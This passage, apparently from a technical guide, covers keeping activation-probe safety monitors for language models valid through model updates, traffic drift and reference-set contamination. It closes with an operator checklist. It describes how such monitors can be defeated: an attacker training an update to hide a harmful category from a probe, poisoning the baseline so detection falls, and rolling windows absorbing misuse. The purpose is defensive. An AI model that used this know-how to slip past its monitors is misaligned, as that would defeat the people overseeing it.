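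Refitting also makes any fault in the update part of the new baseline. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who trains an update to hide one category of harmful prompts from a probe. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts without triggering either the AUROC check or the false-positive check. Rerunning labelled harmful prompts from that category exposed the attack, so operators should rerun such prompts before accepting a new baseline.

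### Coordinates relative to anchor examples

An alternative is to describe activations in a way that changes less when the model does. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace each activation h with its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

rᵢ = arccos((h · aᵢ) / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖))

Here aᵢ is the activation for anchor i. With 300 anchors, each input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. The main version of the method joins the activations from several layers into one long vector before measuring the angles.

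They trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts and then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the range of average drops in AUROC, in percentage points, across four fine-tuning settings.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchors, one layer | Anchors, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0–9.8 | 4.0–7.4 | 3.3–4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8–8.1 | 6.5–13.0 | 0.1–1.2 |

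On the larger model, single-layer anchors did worse than ordinary probes in most settings. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining layers, but the comparison did not include an ordinary probe that reads all six layers together.

Recomputing the anchors' activations with the updated model didn't reliably help. For the joined layers, it increased the loss in several settings, for example from 3.6 to 6.5 points in one fine-tune of the smaller model.

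The same method can transfer a probe to an entirely different model. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC in each type of task. But transferred probes for predicting correct mathematical answers reached only 52% on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 78% for a probe trained on that model.

These are supervised probes too. A Mahalanobis baseline on 300 angles would need a covariance matrix with only 45,150 distinct entries, compared with 8.4 million for 4,096 coordinates. No one has tested whether this baseline would stay valid after an update and still detect unforeseen anomalies.

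### Fixed, rolling and refitted reference sets

When traffic changes, the operator can keep the original reference set, use a rolling window of recent traffic, or refit the baseline at intervals. Suppose the average score on one task rises by 0.02 standard deviations a day for 150 days. All three baselines start with a threshold that flags 1% of sessions. The rolling window and the refit both use the previous 30 days of traffic, and the refit happens at the end of day 90. The table gives the share of sessions flagged under each baseline.

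| Day | Total drift | Fixed set | Rolling window | Periodic refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| 90 | 1.8 | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| 120 | 2.4 | 53% | 2% | 8% |
| 150 | 3.0 | 75% | 2% | 20% |

The rolling window is always 0.31 behind the current score, so it absorbs nearly all of the drift. This avoids the useless alarms that the fixed set produces when developers adopt a new programming library, but it also hides a growing number of people misusing the product.

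An operator can use a recent baseline for daily alarms and keep the fixed one to check for drift. This check is much more sensitive with daily averages than with individual sessions. With 100 independent sessions a day, the daily average has a standard error of 0.1, so a drift of 0.3 on day 15 is already three standard errors. The fixed baseline would flag only 2% of individual sessions that day. Before replacing a baseline, reviewers should read a sample of sessions that the old one flags and the new one would accept.

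Adjusting the threshold to flag a constant share of live traffic is riskier, because the share of harmful requests can change. In Shire and Kim's experiments on one dataset, probes detected 37 to 42% of harmful prompts before the update. Shire and Kim then transferred the threshold using unlabelled traffic in which the harmful share had risen from 1% to 5%. Detection fell to 20.5 to 22.9%, because keeping the flagged share constant despite the extra harmful prompts required a higher threshold.

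### Learning from flagged inputs

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu et al., 2025) describes a safety classifier that updates itself when it receives unfamiliar prompts. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt's activation to the nearer of two means, one for safe and one for unsafe training prompts. If the distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training distances, the system trains the classifier on that prompt with LoRA.

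The detector, which had already been trained on other jailbreaks, caught 95.5% of prompts from ten jailbreak methods. The classifier typically reached its best performance on a new method after two updates. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at about 85% on ordinary prompts.

AdaptiveGuard avoids learning harmful traffic as normal mainly by learning only from prompts it flags. In the experiments, it learned these as examples of unsafe prompts. This label was always correct because Yang and colleagues used only known jailbreaks that the detector had caught.

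In real use, the same rule could train the classifier to treat harmless but novel prompts as unsafe. The published precision of 96.8% implies that the detector flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. On a service with a million requests a day, 100 of them jailbreaks, it would flag about 35,000 harmless requests and 95 jailbreaks. More than 99% of the updates would then use the wrong label.

The updates also change the activations that the detector reads, so its stored means and covariance could become outdated. Yang and colleagues tested the classifier after the updates, but not the detector. A safer system would send flagged prompts to reviewers first. Harmless prompts could then join the next reference set, and harmful ones could train a supervised probe.

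### How contamination hides an anomaly

Suppose a share ε of the reference set contains an anomaly that adds m to a score whose normal mean is 0 and variance is 1. The estimated mean and variance become

mean = εm

variance = 1 + ε(1 − ε)m²

Both changes raise the threshold. The table uses the anomaly from the worked example, m = 3, with a threshold 2.326 estimated standard deviations above the estimated centre. The last column replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.483 times the median distance from the median. For clean normal data, this scaled distance equals the standard deviation.

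| Contaminated share | Estimated mean | Estimated variance | Detected, mean and standard deviation | Detected, medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 1% | 0.03 | 1.09 | 71% | 74% |
| 5% | 0.15 | 1.43 | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.81 | 33% | 58% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 2.44 | 11% | 32% |

With 10% contamination, detection falls to 33%, compared with 65% in the earlier example, where only the user's mean was contaminated. The false-positive rate also falls, from 1% to 0.03%, so a contaminated monitor can look unusually reliable.

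This effect also applies to larger anomalies, because they inflate the variance more. For any m, the average anomaly lies at most √((1 − ε)/ε) estimated standard deviations from the estimated mean. This limit is 3 at 10% contamination and falls below the threshold of 2.326 when contamination exceeds about 16%.

A threshold based on the highest normal scores is even easier to corrupt. Shire and Kim set a threshold to flag the top 1% of 1,000 harmless prompts, then replaced ten of those prompts with the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts. Those ten made up the entire top 1%, and the new threshold caught only 0.6 to 1.7% of harmful prompts. In four of nine tests, replacing five prompts this way reduced detection by at least 10 percentage points.

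Medians limit the damage from a few extreme examples. The minimum covariance determinant does something similar for whole activations by fitting the baseline to the most tightly grouped subset of examples. That subset must contain more examples than there are dimensions, so the method is often practical only after reducing the number of dimensions.

No robust estimate can tell a rare attack from a rare harmless group. If 1% of the reference set is in Swahili, a method that ignores the most distant 5% may remove all the Swahili examples and bring back false alarms on Swahili text. Robust estimates also fail when the fault affects most of the examples, as with backdoored models that misbehave on clean inputs or conversations that decline from the first turn. The operator then needs a reference from another source.

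Limiting how many sessions each account can contribute makes deliberate contamination harder. If 10,000 accounts contribute five sessions each, an attacker with one account controls 0.01% of the baseline and would need 100 accounts to control 1%.

### A maintenance checklist

**Revalidate the baseline when:**

- the model gets a new version or any fine-tuning, including LoRA. Quantization deserves at least a quick check;
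- the system prompt, chat template or inference software changes, since these can change activations even if the weights stay the same;
- a new product, language or large customer changes the traffic;
- an investigation finds misuse from the period that supplied the reference set;
- a fixed interval has passed, such as three months, even if nothing seems to have changed.

**Log:**

- the exact model version, numerical precision, template, layer and token position;
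- the source and date of every reference example, with its text if privacy rules allow;
- the mean, covariance, threshold, target false-positive rate and number of calibration examples;
- what counts as one alarm, when the monitor runs and what it is supposed to detect, which are among the items that Gao recommends fixing in advance;
- reviewers' decisions on alarms, and every earlier baseline, so that the operator can go back to one.

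**Treat the baseline as expired when:**

- the estimated false-positive rate on stored harmless prompts has doubled or halved. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, chance alone can produce anywhere from about 4 to 17 alarms, so the estimate from the mean and standard deviation is a useful second check;
- the monitor catches fewer of the stored harmful prompts;
- the average squared distance of normal inputs moves away from its value on the original held-out set;
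- alarms suddenly become rarer without an explanation, or start to cluster in one task or language;
- new inputs lie farther from every cluster centre or anchor. Bakker and Louizos saw this when they moved from curated prompts to real conversations, where their probes also transferred poorly.
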